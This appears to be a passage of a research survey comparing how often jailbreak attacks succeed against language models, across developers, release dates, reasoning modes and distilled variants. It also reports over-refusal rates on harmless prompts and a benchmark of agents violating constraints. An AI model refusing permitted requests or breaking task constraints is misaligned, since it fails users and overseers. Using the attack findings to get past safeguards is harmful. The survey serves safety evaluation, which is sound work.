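Xu and colleagues tested for exposure directly. They first ran 13 attack methods on ten models, using harmful requests from HarmBench, released in early 2024. They concluded that recent models are much more robust than earlier ones.

They then wrote new questions that overlap as little as possible with HarmBench and repeated the attacks on nine of the models. The table shows each model's average ASR across the 13 methods.

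| Model | Year | Parameters | Weights | HarmBench | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | undisclosed | closed | 59% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 2023 | 7B | open | 62% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8B | open | 42% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 7B | open | 57% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671B (37B active) | open | 62% | 61% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | undisclosed | closed | 17% | 26% |
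| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | undisclosed | closed | 35% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | undisclosed | closed | 24% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | undisclosed | closed | 23% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 235B (22B active) | open | 62% | 61% |

The improvement is limited to closed models. Qwen3-235B, the newest open-weight model, does no better than Mistral 7B, the oldest, and Llama 3 8B is the only open-weight model below 50% on both sets. The survey lists guardrails among the safety measures of o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these closed models' low rates may be partly due to filters that a downloaded model lacks, rather than to their age.

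Xu and colleagues argue that exposure to HarmBench cannot explain the gap. They report that the newer models' advantage shrank only slightly, from 40.2 points on HarmBench to 36.0 on the new questions, but those figures compare only Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B with the two most robust models, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across all nine models, the four that the survey classes as older had an average ASR about 15 points higher than the five newer ones on HarmBench, but only about 6 points higher on the new questions.

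Exposure would produce a shrinking gap, but the evidence is thin. Almost all the rates on the new questions are multiples of 2%, which suggests a set of only about 50 questions. Two tables in the survey also give different averages for Qwen2.5 7B, 52% and 62%, on what appears to be the same test. The survey counts Qwen2.5 7B as older than HarmBench, although Alibaba's technical report for Qwen2.5 dates from December 2024.

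In a second check, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on HarmBench itself. Their average ASR fell by 27.9 points on HarmBench and by 26.1 points on the new questions, so training on a public benchmark can make a model more robust beyond the questions it has memorized. After this training, the two models still had an average ASR of 32.1% on HarmBench, against 19.8% for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Exposure to the benchmark therefore doesn't fully explain that gap. The remaining difference doesn't show that newer models are safer, because the comparison is between small open-weight models and closed commercial ones.

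### Trends across many developers

Giskard also plots Phare safety scores against release date and finds that recent models are generally safer. The trend line has an R² of 0.27, so date accounts for about 27% of the variation between models. The scores cover much more than harmful compliance. The benchmark also tests factual accuracy and social bias (*Phare*, 2025), and its harmful-content module includes requests that could encourage disordered eating.

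Results differ across the modules. Newer models do no better on misinformation, factual accuracy or encoded harmful requests, and the date trend for bias has an R² of 0.00 in Giskard's analysis. Giskard (December 2025) described progress in security as stagnating and said some newer models did no better than models from a year and a half earlier.

Newer models are also more capable, so a safety trend by release date could be a capability trend. In Phare, a model's rating from human users predicts safety about as well as date does, with an R² of 0.30. Capability seems to matter less for resistance to deliberate attacks. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, reported that capability scores explain only about 10% of the variation in that resistance (R² = 0.097). Within six months, the time the institute's testers needed to break some models rose from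 10 minutes to 7 hours, though they still broke every system they tested. Davies credits such gains to engineering investment, and six months seems short for gradual, industry-wide change to produce them.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (May 2025) found that newer models were not consistently safer in PandaBench, which covers 49 open and closed models and 19 attack methods. Newer models also differed from one another more than older models did, and some Qwen3 models did worse than Qwen2.5. Without added defenses, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had attack success rates below 3%, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 1.7B exceeded 20%. These rates are low partly because an attack counted only if the judge gave it the maximum score of 10.

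The growing spread matters for family rankings. If some companies improve quickly and others do not, the average model changes little, and the same difference in release date can correspond to a large safety difference for one developer and none for another. Subtracting one average date effect from every model would then correct some families too much and others too little.

### Four generations of Gemma

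Following one family over time holds the developer fixed. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran an automated search for attacks against four generations of Google's Gemma, running each search three times from different random starting points. An attack counted as successful if a judge model labeled the response both non-refusing and harmful.

| Model | ASR, automated search (mean ± SD) | ASR, unmodified HarmBench requests | Non-refusal rate, automated search |
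|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 7B | 21.3% ± 3.7 | 5.2% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.0% ± 10.6 | 5.2% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.7% ± 1.3 | 11.3% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.3% ± 4.2 | 4.6% | 33.9% |

Gemma 3 was the least safe generation and Gemma 4 the safest. All three runs against Gemma 3 had a higher ASR than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But three runs per model are too few for statistical significance. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them separate the results completely, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.10.

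Mitra suggests that Gemma 3 may have regressed because it was the first generation to accept images, which required changes that could have disrupted earlier safety training. Different training data, a changed preference-training recipe or greater capability could also explain the regression.

Size is another possible explanation, as the models grow from 7B to 31B. Given the size trend within Gemma 3 in SSP-Bench, the step from 9B to 12B may have contributed to the rise, but size can't explain why the 31B Gemma 4 has the lowest rate. In SSP-Bench, by contrast, Gemma 4 31B has a higher unsafe rate than Gemma 3 12B, though the two models may not have answered the same prompts.

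The averages also hide how much the improvement varies by type of harm. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the ASR for cybercrime fell from 83.3% to 1.9%, while for misinformation it fell only from 79.6% to 52.8%. A benchmark with mostly cybercrime questions would therefore show a much larger improvement between the two generations than one with mostly misinformation questions.

Mitra also took the attacks found for each generation and ran them on the other three. Only 1.4% to 7.9% produced harmful answers, whether the attacks came from an older or a newer model. An attack set developed against one model can therefore make other models look safe because nobody tuned it to them. Standard attack sets often predate the newest models in a comparison, which may favor those models.

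### When every non-refusal counts as harmful

The first version of Mitra's paper counted every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack. Many of these answers were on topic but harmless, so the measure made the models look much less safe than they are. The revised version, from November 2026, keeps that measure and adds a second.

The size of the inflation depends on h, the share of non-refusals that are actually harmful:

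non-refusal rate = ASR / h

For Gemma 3, 33.7% of attacks produced harmful answers and 68.7% got something other than a refusal, so h, the harmful share of non-refusals, is about 0.49 and the non-refusal rate is about twice the ASR. Across the four generations, the non-refusal rate is two to three times the ASR. For the replayed attacks it is 6 to 16 times the ASR, because only about 6% to 17% of the non-refusals were harmful. The generations rank in the same order of safety on either measure.

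The order could change in a comparison of models from different developers, because h varies from model to model. A model that often gives harmless general advice has a low h and looks much less safe when the test counts non-refusals. Safe-completion training encourages this kind of answer, so the error may grow as more developers adopt it.

Judges that look for refusal phrases make a similar mistake. Shen and colleagues found that such a judge gave much higher attack success rates than judges based on language models. Its agreement with them (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.07 to 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

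Judging harm directly also has problems. In Mitra's audit, a larger judge model confirmed the "harmful" label on only 34 of the 46 answers that the original judge had labeled harmful.

### Do rankings of developers last?

A model family's attack success rate can rise or fall between releases while the ranking of families stays the same. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested this by sending the same 726 single-turn prompts, half of them including an image, to four models that accept both text and images, and later to their successors. People rated each answer for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, and any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack.

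A follow-up, *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026), covers the same model pairs in English and adds Mexican Spanish for the successor models.

| Older and newer model | First study | Follow-up, English only |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large (Mistral) | 62% → 55% | 62.4% → 50.5% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni (Alibaba) | 39% → 34% | 38.6% → 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 19% → 27% | 19.2% → 18.1% |
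| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9% → 19% | 10.7% → 11.3% |

The four developers rank in the same order in both generations and both studies, but the direction of change between generations is less reliable. GPT's rate rose by 8 points in the first study and fell by about 1 point in the follow-up, which used nine of the twelve English-speaking raters. If both studies rated the same answers, the three raters left out must have marked more than half of GPT-5's answers as at least mildly harmful. A few strict raters can therefore make a small improvement look like a regression. The follow-up reports that rates fell in three of the four families, but its headline figures for the newer models include the Spanish answers. In English, GPT's rate fell too little to mean much.

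The English order reversed in Spanish, where attacks succeeded against Qwen Omni 35.6% of the time and against Pixtral Large 32.0% of the time.

Pixtral Large has 124B parameters, about ten times as many as Pixtral 12B, so its improvement could come from its size as well as its newer training.

Newer models also had mixed results as agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product lines on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model had a lower violation rate in five lines and a higher one in four. The clearest increases were in Grok, by 22.8 points, and GPT, by 14.9 points. Of Alibaba's two lines, the larger Qwen model improved and the smaller one got worse, though both changes were within the margin of error.

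We would expect a stable order in the multimodal studies if some companies consistently put more into safety. The same order would also appear if those companies kept running filters on their own servers. Ford and colleagues could not see whether such filters were running, because they reached every model through its developer's paid interface.

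## How do reasoning variants change the result?

Turning on reasoning can make the same model look three times as unsafe, somewhat safer or no different. The result depends on the model, the attack and whether the test counts harmful text in the reasoning. Training a model on another model's written reasoning can change its refusals far more than turning on reasoning does.

We learn little about the effect of reasoning by comparing reasoning models with other models that also differ in developer, size and date. Three kinds of comparison hold most of these factors fixed. The first runs one model with reasoning switched on and then off, so the weights are identical. The second compares two models that a developer post-trained from the same pretrained base, one for reasoning and one for ordinary chat. The third compares a distilled model with its parent, the model it was before it trained on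 a stronger model's outputs. In the second and third comparisons, the two models share their size and pretraining.

### One model with reasoning on and off

The largest set of such pairs comes from *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, a January 2026 study from Huawei. Li, Zhen and colleagues tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families, with between 3B and 235B total parameters, on five public datasets. AdvBench, XSTest and HarmBench supplied a few hundred direct requests each. SorryBench (9,236 prompts) and StrongREJECT (11,573) consist mostly of requests that their makers reworded to get past refusals. The researchers also ran the prompts with four single-turn attacks of their own, a weaker and a stronger type at two intensities each. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba, labeled each response nine times, and the majority label counted.

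Ten of the 32 models can run in either mode. For four of them, the study gives exact ASRs on SorryBench without the added attacks.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, counting only the answer | Reasoning on, counting reasoning and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.79% | 11.48% | 15.63% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (3B active) | 6.47% | 9.25% | 15.43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.03% | 13.30% | 21.88% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (12B active) | 14.92% | 9.12% | 12.31% |
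| Average | 9.30% | 10.79% | 16.31% |

Qwen3-32B gives unsafe responses about half as often as GLM-4.5-Air with reasoning off, but almost twice as often with reasoning on. A ranking of Qwen against GLM could therefore reverse depending on the reasoning setting. Many papers don't report this setting, including Cisco's, which tested both models.

The effect of reasoning mode also differs by developer. On the two datasets with reworded requests, reasoning lowered the ASR of GLM-4.5-Air, both gpt-oss models and ByteDance's Seed-OSS, and raised it for the Qwen3 models and Huawei's own openPangu, so no single correction would suit all of these families.

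The gpt-oss pairs give a less clean comparison than the others because OpenAI lets users choose a reasoning effort level but not turn reasoning off. The Huawei researchers tried to force the models to answer directly, but one of their printed examples shows gpt-oss-20b reasoning anyway.

A smaller study found almost no effect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests, 132 from SorryBench and 68 from real chatbot conversations, to 16 open and closed models. GPT-5.5 judged whether each response delivered what the user asked for, and it agreed with human labels on 95 of 100 test cases. Four of the models ran with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on changed the share of requests that a model did not fulfill from 63.0% to 61.5% for Qwen3-32B and from 68.0% to 67.0% for Qwen3-8B. The share changed by half a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and one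 point for GPT-5.3, both closed models. The largest change, 1.5 points, was three requests out of 200.

Model size made a bigger difference in the same study. Llama 3.1 8B left 91.5% of the requests unfulfilled, and the 70B version left 77.0%. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B left 68.0% unfulfilled and Qwen3 32B left 63.0%. The larger model fulfilled more requests in both families, even though these were mostly plain requests, on which larger models often do better.

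The two studies disagree most about Qwen3-32B. Part of the difference probably comes from the requests, since most of the SorryBench prompts in the Huawei study reword a base set of 440. Part comes from the scoring rule, since Li, Wang and colleagues scored the requested output and apparently ignored the reasoning. Their sample was also small enough to miss a real change of a few points.

Reasoning changed the style of Qwen3-32B's refusals more than their number. Bare refusals, which give no reason, fell from 18.3% to 8.9% of its refusals, and more of the rest explained what was wrong with the request. A judge that searches for stock refusal phrases could make that change look like a change in safety.

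The evidence that reasoning helps is clearest under the strongest attacks. When Li, Zhen and colleagues added their most effective attack to AdvBench, gpt-oss-120b had an ASR of 35.2% without reasoning and 0% with it. Averaged over all 32 models and five datasets, the ASR under that attack was 5.8 points lower with reasoning. This average is weaker evidence than comparisons of the same model in both modes because it includes models that have only one mode. The researchers suggest that written reasoning helps a model recognize a harmful request after an attack has pushed it toward compliance, and their printed examples are consistent with this.

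### Does unsafe reasoning count as unsafe output?

The Huawei study counts a response as safe only if the judge finds both the reasoning and the answer safe. If R is the share of prompts with unsafe reasoning, A the share with unsafe answers and B the share with both, then

ASR = R + A − B

For Qwen3-32B on SorryBench, the judge found the reasoning unsafe on 16.76% of prompts and the answer unsafe on 13.30%. The ASR, which counts a prompt if either is unsafe, is 21.88%, so both were unsafe on 8.18%. A judge reading only the answers would miss the 8.58% of prompts where only the reasoning was unsafe, and a judge reading only the reasoning would miss the 5.12% where only the answer was.

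There is a strong case for counting the reasoning of open-weight models, because anyone who runs the model can read it, and instructions there are as usable as instructions in the answer. In one of the study's examples, Qwen3-14B, under attack, outlines in its reasoning how to make a weapon and then declines in its answer. A hosted service that hides the reasoning would show the user only the answer.

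A model has to discuss a harmful request to decide against it, and a judge can mistake that discussion for harmful help. Li, Zhen and colleagues report that Qwen3Guard has a slight tendency to make this mistake. In their example, gpt-oss-20b reasons about a request for fake news and refuses, and the judge labels the reasoning safe about 80% of the time, controversial 10% and unsafe 10%. Majority voting nearly eliminates such errors. If each vote has a 10% chance of being wrong, at least five of nine votes are wrong only about once in 1,000 cases. Voting doesn't help when the judge misreads the same reasoning most of the time, and the researchers don't estimate how common such cases are.

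Counting both the reasoning and the answer also gives a reasoning model two chances to fail, while other models have one, so this rule can only raise its failure rate. The difference grows under attack. With the strongest attack on SorryBench, nine reasoning models had an average failure rate of 32.50% when the judge counted both texts and 16.61% when it counted only the answers. Qwen3-32B's answer-only rate was also 16.61%, not far above its 13.30% without an attack, but its share of unsafe reasoning doubled to 33.39%. Studies that report both rates let readers choose the one that fits how they will use the model.

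### Two models from one base

Some developers post-train separate reasoning and chat models from one base instead of building a reasoning switch into a single model. Alibaba released Qwen3-Next this way in September 2025, and both versions have 80B total and 3B active parameters. In the Huawei study's overall ranking, which uses each model's highest ASR on each dataset, the reasoning version is one of the three safest of the 32 models, while the chat version ranks below Gemma 3 12B. Size, pretraining and release date can't explain that gap, because the two versions share all three.

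Without added attacks, the reasoning versions of Qwen3-Next and of a similar 30B pair did somewhat worse than the chat versions, as did the Qwen3 models with a switch to turn reasoning on or off. But in Mistral's pair, the 14B Ministral 3 models of December 2025, the reasoning version was consistently less safe. Li, Zhen and colleagues call this pattern unique among their 13 families, but Mistral's is one of only three pairs they tested with separate reasoning and chat versions.

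DeepSeek trained the chat model DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1 from the same 671B base. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that in the company's own tests, V3 gave unsafe responses to about 15% of harmful questions and R1 to 25.2%. With DeepSeek's external filter on, the rates fell to roughly 5% and 10%. The unfiltered rates apply to downloaded copies. Without the filter, R1 refused outright only 5.6% of the time, which was partly intentional because DeepSeek prefers a safe answer with a warning to a refusal.

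Training can matter more than whether a model reasons. Under one added attack, the reasoning mode of Alibaba's first Qwen3-30B-A3B had an attack success rate of 16.76%, while a separate reasoning version released three months later had a rate of 1.97%.

### Distilled models and their parents

DeepSeek trained its six distilled models by supervised learning on 800,000 samples it had prepared with R1, without reinforcement learning (*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, 2026). R1 had gone through a safety stage that used 106,000 labeled prompts. DeepSeek documents no such stage for the distilled models, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025).

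The Huawei study compared five models distilled from R1 with models it identified as their parents. In its overall ranking, the distilled models were consistently less safe. But under the weaker type of added attack, distillation made two of the five more resistant and barely changed two others. For the fifth, a 70B Llama model, the attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 7.9% to 58.6%.

The paper names that model's parent as Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, but DeepSeek's documentation lists Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, according to a table reproduced in the blog post *DeepSeek vs ChatGPT 2025* (2025). PromptLayer's catalog page, *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B*, also gives Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

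The models that scored 7.9% and 58.6% therefore differ by two changes. Meta revised the post-training between July and December 2024 to produce Llama 3.3, and DeepSeek then distilled R1 into Llama 3.3. The rise of 50.7 points combines the effects of both. If Llama 3.3 had an ASR of 20% on this test, for example, distillation would account for 38.6 points. If Llama 3.3 had a lower ASR than Llama 3.1, distillation would account for more than 50.7. Meta's revision seems unlikely to explain most of such a large rise, but measuring the effect of distillation would require testing Llama 3.3.

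The 70B model may also stand out because its parent had more refusal training, and so more refusal behavior to lose. According to DeepSeek's table, it is the only one of the six whose parent had been through full post-training as a chat model. The others started from base models, such as Qwen2.5-32B, or from Qwen2.5-Math models that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics.

The choice of parent also matters for the Qwen models. Comparing the distilled 32B model with the base Qwen2.5-32B measures the effect of distillation, while comparing it with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the better-known chat model, shows how DeepSeek's post-training differs from Alibaba's.

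*aiXamine* (2025), a test suite that covers both safety and over-refusal, found that distilled models also generally refused fewer harmless prompts. A drop in refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts suggests a general loss of refusal behavior, since becoming worse only at recognizing harm would not lead a model to answer more harmless prompts.

Like DeepSeek's six distilled models, Qwen3-8B is distilled from a larger model. Alibaba used its own 235B model and skipped the reinforcement learning stages that the larger model went through, as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out. Comparing Qwen3 models of different sizes therefore also means comparing different training recipes.

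### Why reasoning training can weaken refusal

The simplest explanation is that training on mathematics and code rewards a model for working through every problem to an answer. If the training data contains no refusals, nothing preserves the refusals the model learned earlier. *FalseReject* (2025) supports this account. Models fine-tuned only on general reasoning data answered nearly all harmless requests but did very badly on safety tests. Adding examples of reasoning about borderline requests raised safety above that of comparable non-reasoning models, while over-refusal stayed very low.

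Another explanation is that the model still recognizes the harm and then fails to act on it. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for this inside the models. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal state as it processes text. The probe estimates the probability that the model will refuse as

P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of numbers that makes up the internal state at one token, w and b are values the probe learns from examples, and σ again gives a value between 0 and 1. After training on 256 examples, it predicted refusals with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers then applied it to every token of the reasoning.

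In models with poor safety scores, such as the 7B and 8B models distilled from R1, the estimated probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and leveled off at about the same value as in safer models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, a drop Yin and colleagues call the refusal cliff. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model and Qwen3 in reasoning mode showed little or no drop.

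The probe might partly detect harmful subject matter, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary chat. Two interventions give stronger evidence. The first was to disable some of the attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A small number of heads pushed the model away from refusing, and disabling 3% of them brought the ASR below 10%. The second was to retrain the two distilled models on just 700 safety examples, those with the largest drop. The ASR on JailbreakBench, a set of direct requests, fell from 32.0% to 5.0% for the 8B model and from 31.2% to 3.0% for the 7B model. If so few examples are enough, the models had probably kept most of their ability to recognize harm. The results include scores on knowledge and reasoning exams but no over-refusal rate, so some of the gain could come from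 refusing more requests of every kind.

The cliff can't explain every pair. Qwen3 showed little of it, yet the Qwen3 models are the ones whose ASR rose on SorryBench with reasoning on.

What a model writes early in its reasoning can also determine whether it complies. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, generated five pieces of reasoning for each, and then generated five answers from each piece. Answers generated from the same reasoning agreed with one another much more than answers to the same request in general. In the 8B Llama model distilled from R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome. For one request, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same openings had broadly similar effects in the 7B Qwen model distilled from R1,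 so the two models apparently acquired this behaviour from R1 despite their different family names. Running each request only once will give noisier results for such models. In gpt-oss-20b, the decision formed more gradually as the reasoning progressed.

### Safety training that uses the reasoning

The gradual pattern in gpt-oss-20b fits OpenAI's use of deliberative alignment to train it. In this method, the model first learns from examples to recall and apply the safety policy, and a judge model then rewards good decisions during reinforcement learning. Reasoning that checks a request against a policy can make a model safer, but reasoning learned only from mathematics may not.

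Researchers have given DeepSeek's distilled models similar training. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) reports that the 32B version fully refused 26.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts before the training and 81.0% afterward. Refusals of safe prompts rose slightly.

In SSP-Bench, gpt-oss-20b rarely gave unsafe answers but refused about a fifth of the harmless prompts. A family comparison based only on harmful requests would miss those refusals.

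Methods differ widely in how they trade off protection against over-refusal. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared several on 500 everyday requests and a set of harmful ones. SafeChain kept over-refusal low but gave limited protection, while R2D refused most harmful requests along with many harmless ones. The paper's own method, which trains the model to make the safety decision before it starts reasoning, did better on the two measures combined but still refused some harmless requests. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) addresses over-refusal by also rewarding the model for reasoning that a harmless prompt is safe and then answering it.

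### Rankings that mix reasoning and other models

In the Phare results, Giskard found no statistically significant overall difference in safety between reasoning models and others, but reasoning models did better at correcting false claims and avoiding harmful guidance. The comparison did not match each reasoning model with a non-reasoning counterpart, so the overall result could hide a benefit for some developers and a cost for others.

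The Huawei study's ranking puts models with two reasoning modes at a disadvantage. It takes each model's highest ASR across the attack conditions on each dataset, then averages the results over the five datasets. Models with one mode faced five conditions, counting the run without an added attack, while models with two modes faced the four added attacks in both. Extra conditions can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. Even so, gpt-oss ranked at the top.

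Li, Zhen and colleagues found no general relationship between size and safety. Within families, the larger models were less safe in gpt-oss, Qwen, Llama and the models distilled from R1, and safer only in Gemma 3, which they tested at 12B and 27B. SSP-Bench, which added no attacks, found the larger gpt-oss model safer. Among the models distilled from R1, the largest comes from Meta's chat model and the smaller ones from Alibaba's, so the trend in that group can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the parent model.

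## What gap remains between models of the same size and date?

Some safety gaps between developers remain large when their models are similar in size and age, while others disappear or reverse. Mistral 7B is the clearest example of a gap that remains, since in two separate tests it complied with harmful requests far more often than similar-sized models from Google and Meta.

### How to build a matched set

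Researchers need to set the rules for matching models before they look at any safety scores, because anyone who picks the pairs afterward can make almost any developer look good.

A size band might limit the larger model to twice the parameters of the smaller one, checking total and active parameters separately for mixture-of-experts models. The date window should be shorter than the time a developer takes to revise its post-training, which can be very short. Alibaba's July 2025 reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, for example, was far more resistant to attack than the model released three months earlier. Both models should run in the same reasoning mode, answer the same prompts under the same length limit, and be scored by the same judge.

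Li and colleagues at Huawei tested 32 open-weight models, which make 496 possible pairs. Two models count as matched here if they come from different developers, differ by at most a factor of two in total parameters and three months in release date, and belong to the same type (chat only, reasoning only, or able to do both). With base and distilled models excluded, only five matched pairs remain, involving seven models. Three of the pairs link Llama 3.1 8B, GLM-4 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, all from mid-2024. The other two are gpt-oss-120b with GLM-4.5-Air and gpt-oss-20b with Seed-OSS-36B, from July and August 2025. No Gemma, Mistral or DeepSeek model is in any matched pair.

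Li and colleagues date Mistral 7B v0.3 to September 2023, when the original Mistral 7B came out, but v0.3 is a later revision. Its own release date might put it in the 2024 group.

Adding prompts can't make up for the lost models. It gives a more precise figure for the difference between two particular models, but a claim about two developers needs several models from each. Prompts do matter when rates are low. The number needed per model, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, is roughly

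n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. Telling 20% from 10% takes about 200 prompts, and telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300.

### Small models on 300 plain requests

In October 2026, Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, tested five small models on 300 direct harmful requests covering subjects such as cybercrime, harassment and fraud. A large NVIDIA model judged most of the answers, and a simple rule labeled the short refusals. The intervals in the table are calculated from the counts with Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual margin of error when a rate is close to 0% or 100%:

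[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is 300, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Model | Harmful answers | Rate | 95% interval | Told to answer in 75 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 273 | 91.0% | 87.2% to 93.7% | yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 12.0% | 8.8% to 16.2% | yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22 | 7.3% | 4.9% to 10.9% | yes |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 3.3% | 1.8% to 6.0% | no |
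| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0.7% | 0.2% to 2.4% | no |

Google and Meta released Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B about a month apart in the summer of 2024. The gap between them is 11 points, though sampling error could put it anywhere from about 8 to 16. The gap between Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B is 79 points, which sampling error can't plausibly explain.

The study's main flaw, shown in the last column, is that Maddula asked the Gemma and Mistral models, but not the Llama models, to keep answers under 75 words to save computing time. Short answers have less room for usable detail, so the limit may have lowered the Gemma and Mistral rates and understated their gap to Llama. But an ordinary formatting instruction at the end of a harmful request might also make a model more willing to answer, which would overstate the gap. The comparison between Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B avoids this problem because both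 had the limit.

The other weaknesses apply to all five models. Maddula sampled one answer per prompt and ran compressed versions of the models, which may behave differently from the originals. The study also includes no harmless requests, so it can't show whether Llama 3.1 8B's low rate comes from refusing too much. The labels for harmful help look sound, since a human annotator who did not see the judge's labels agreed with all 14 harmful labels in the audit.

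Maddula also ran gpt-oss-20b, which gave harmful help on 3 of the 300 requests. Part of its run used different generation settings, so Maddula reports that result separately.

The study's most useful idea is a separate category for comprehension failure, where a model misreads the request or answers a different one. The category matters little for plain requests, which produced 4 such failures in 1,500 answers, but a great deal for altered versions of the same requests that are harder to read. On the hardest version, Mistral 7B's harmful-compliance rate fell from 91% to 0%, the same as Llama 3.1 8B's. A test that recorded only "harmful" and "not harmful" would have rated the two equally safe, although Mistral had misunderstood 96.7% of the requests. Gemma 2 9B still gave a safe response to 83% of the requests.

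This category is less reliable than the others. The human annotator agreed with the judge on only 15 of 25 sampled answers to altered prompts that the judge had labeled safe or misunderstood.

### The same size class on a second test

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measures both harmful compliance and over-refusal in 21 open-weight models. One of its benchmarks, OR-Bench, has 655 toxic prompts and 80,359 harmless prompts that look risky. The table shows the OR-Bench results for eight models with 7B to 9B parameters.

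| Model | Released | Harmful-compliance rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 0.00% | 10.38% |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 or 2024, depending on version | 13.79% | 0.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.00% | 7.88% |
| Qwen2 7B | June 2024 | 0.33% | 2.91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 0.46% | 3.67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 0.16% | 0.80% |
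| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | January 2025 | 29.71% | 0.26% |

Meta's Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B are almost tied on harmful compliance. Their rates amount to about two and one harmful answers out of 655, respectively, and a test would need about 18,000 toxic prompts to tell them apart. They clearly differ in over-refusal, though: Llama 3 8B refused about 8,900 of the harmless prompts, while Qwen2.5 7B refused about 640. A comparison based only on harmful requests would miss this difference.

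Those two models came out five months apart. Llama 3.1 8B is a closer match, released two months before Qwen2.5 7B, and it refused 3.67% of the harmless prompts. Comparing it with Qwen2.5 7B reduces the over-refusal gap from about 10 points to 3, because Meta's model became much less cautious in a single revision.

Mistral 7B again stands out, and its age doesn't explain why, since Llama 2 7B is the same size and at least as old but gave no harmful answers. The gap is consistent with the lack of any disclosed safety training for Mistral 7B version 0.2. The size of the gap is much less certain, since Mistral 7B complied with 91% of Maddula's requests and 14% of OR-Bench's.

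Whether Google's or Meta's model has the lower rate of harmful answers depends on the test. Gemma 2 9B had a higher rate than Llama 3.1 8B in Maddula's study and a slightly lower one on OR-Bench. The two models are indistinguishable on OR-Bench, because although Hasan and Biswas report a margin of ±0.00 for models with no harmful answers, zero out of 655 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

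DeepSeek-R1 7B has the highest rate of the 21 models, 29.71%, but this isn't a matched result. DeepSeek made this reasoning model by further training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs.

In the same audit, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, released three months apart, both refused about 0.3% of the harmless prompts, but Llama gave harmful help on 4.36% of the toxic prompts and Qwen on none. At 7B to 8B, Meta's models were more cautious than Qwen's and the two developers tied on harm, so a matched comparison at one size doesn't settle how the whole families compare.

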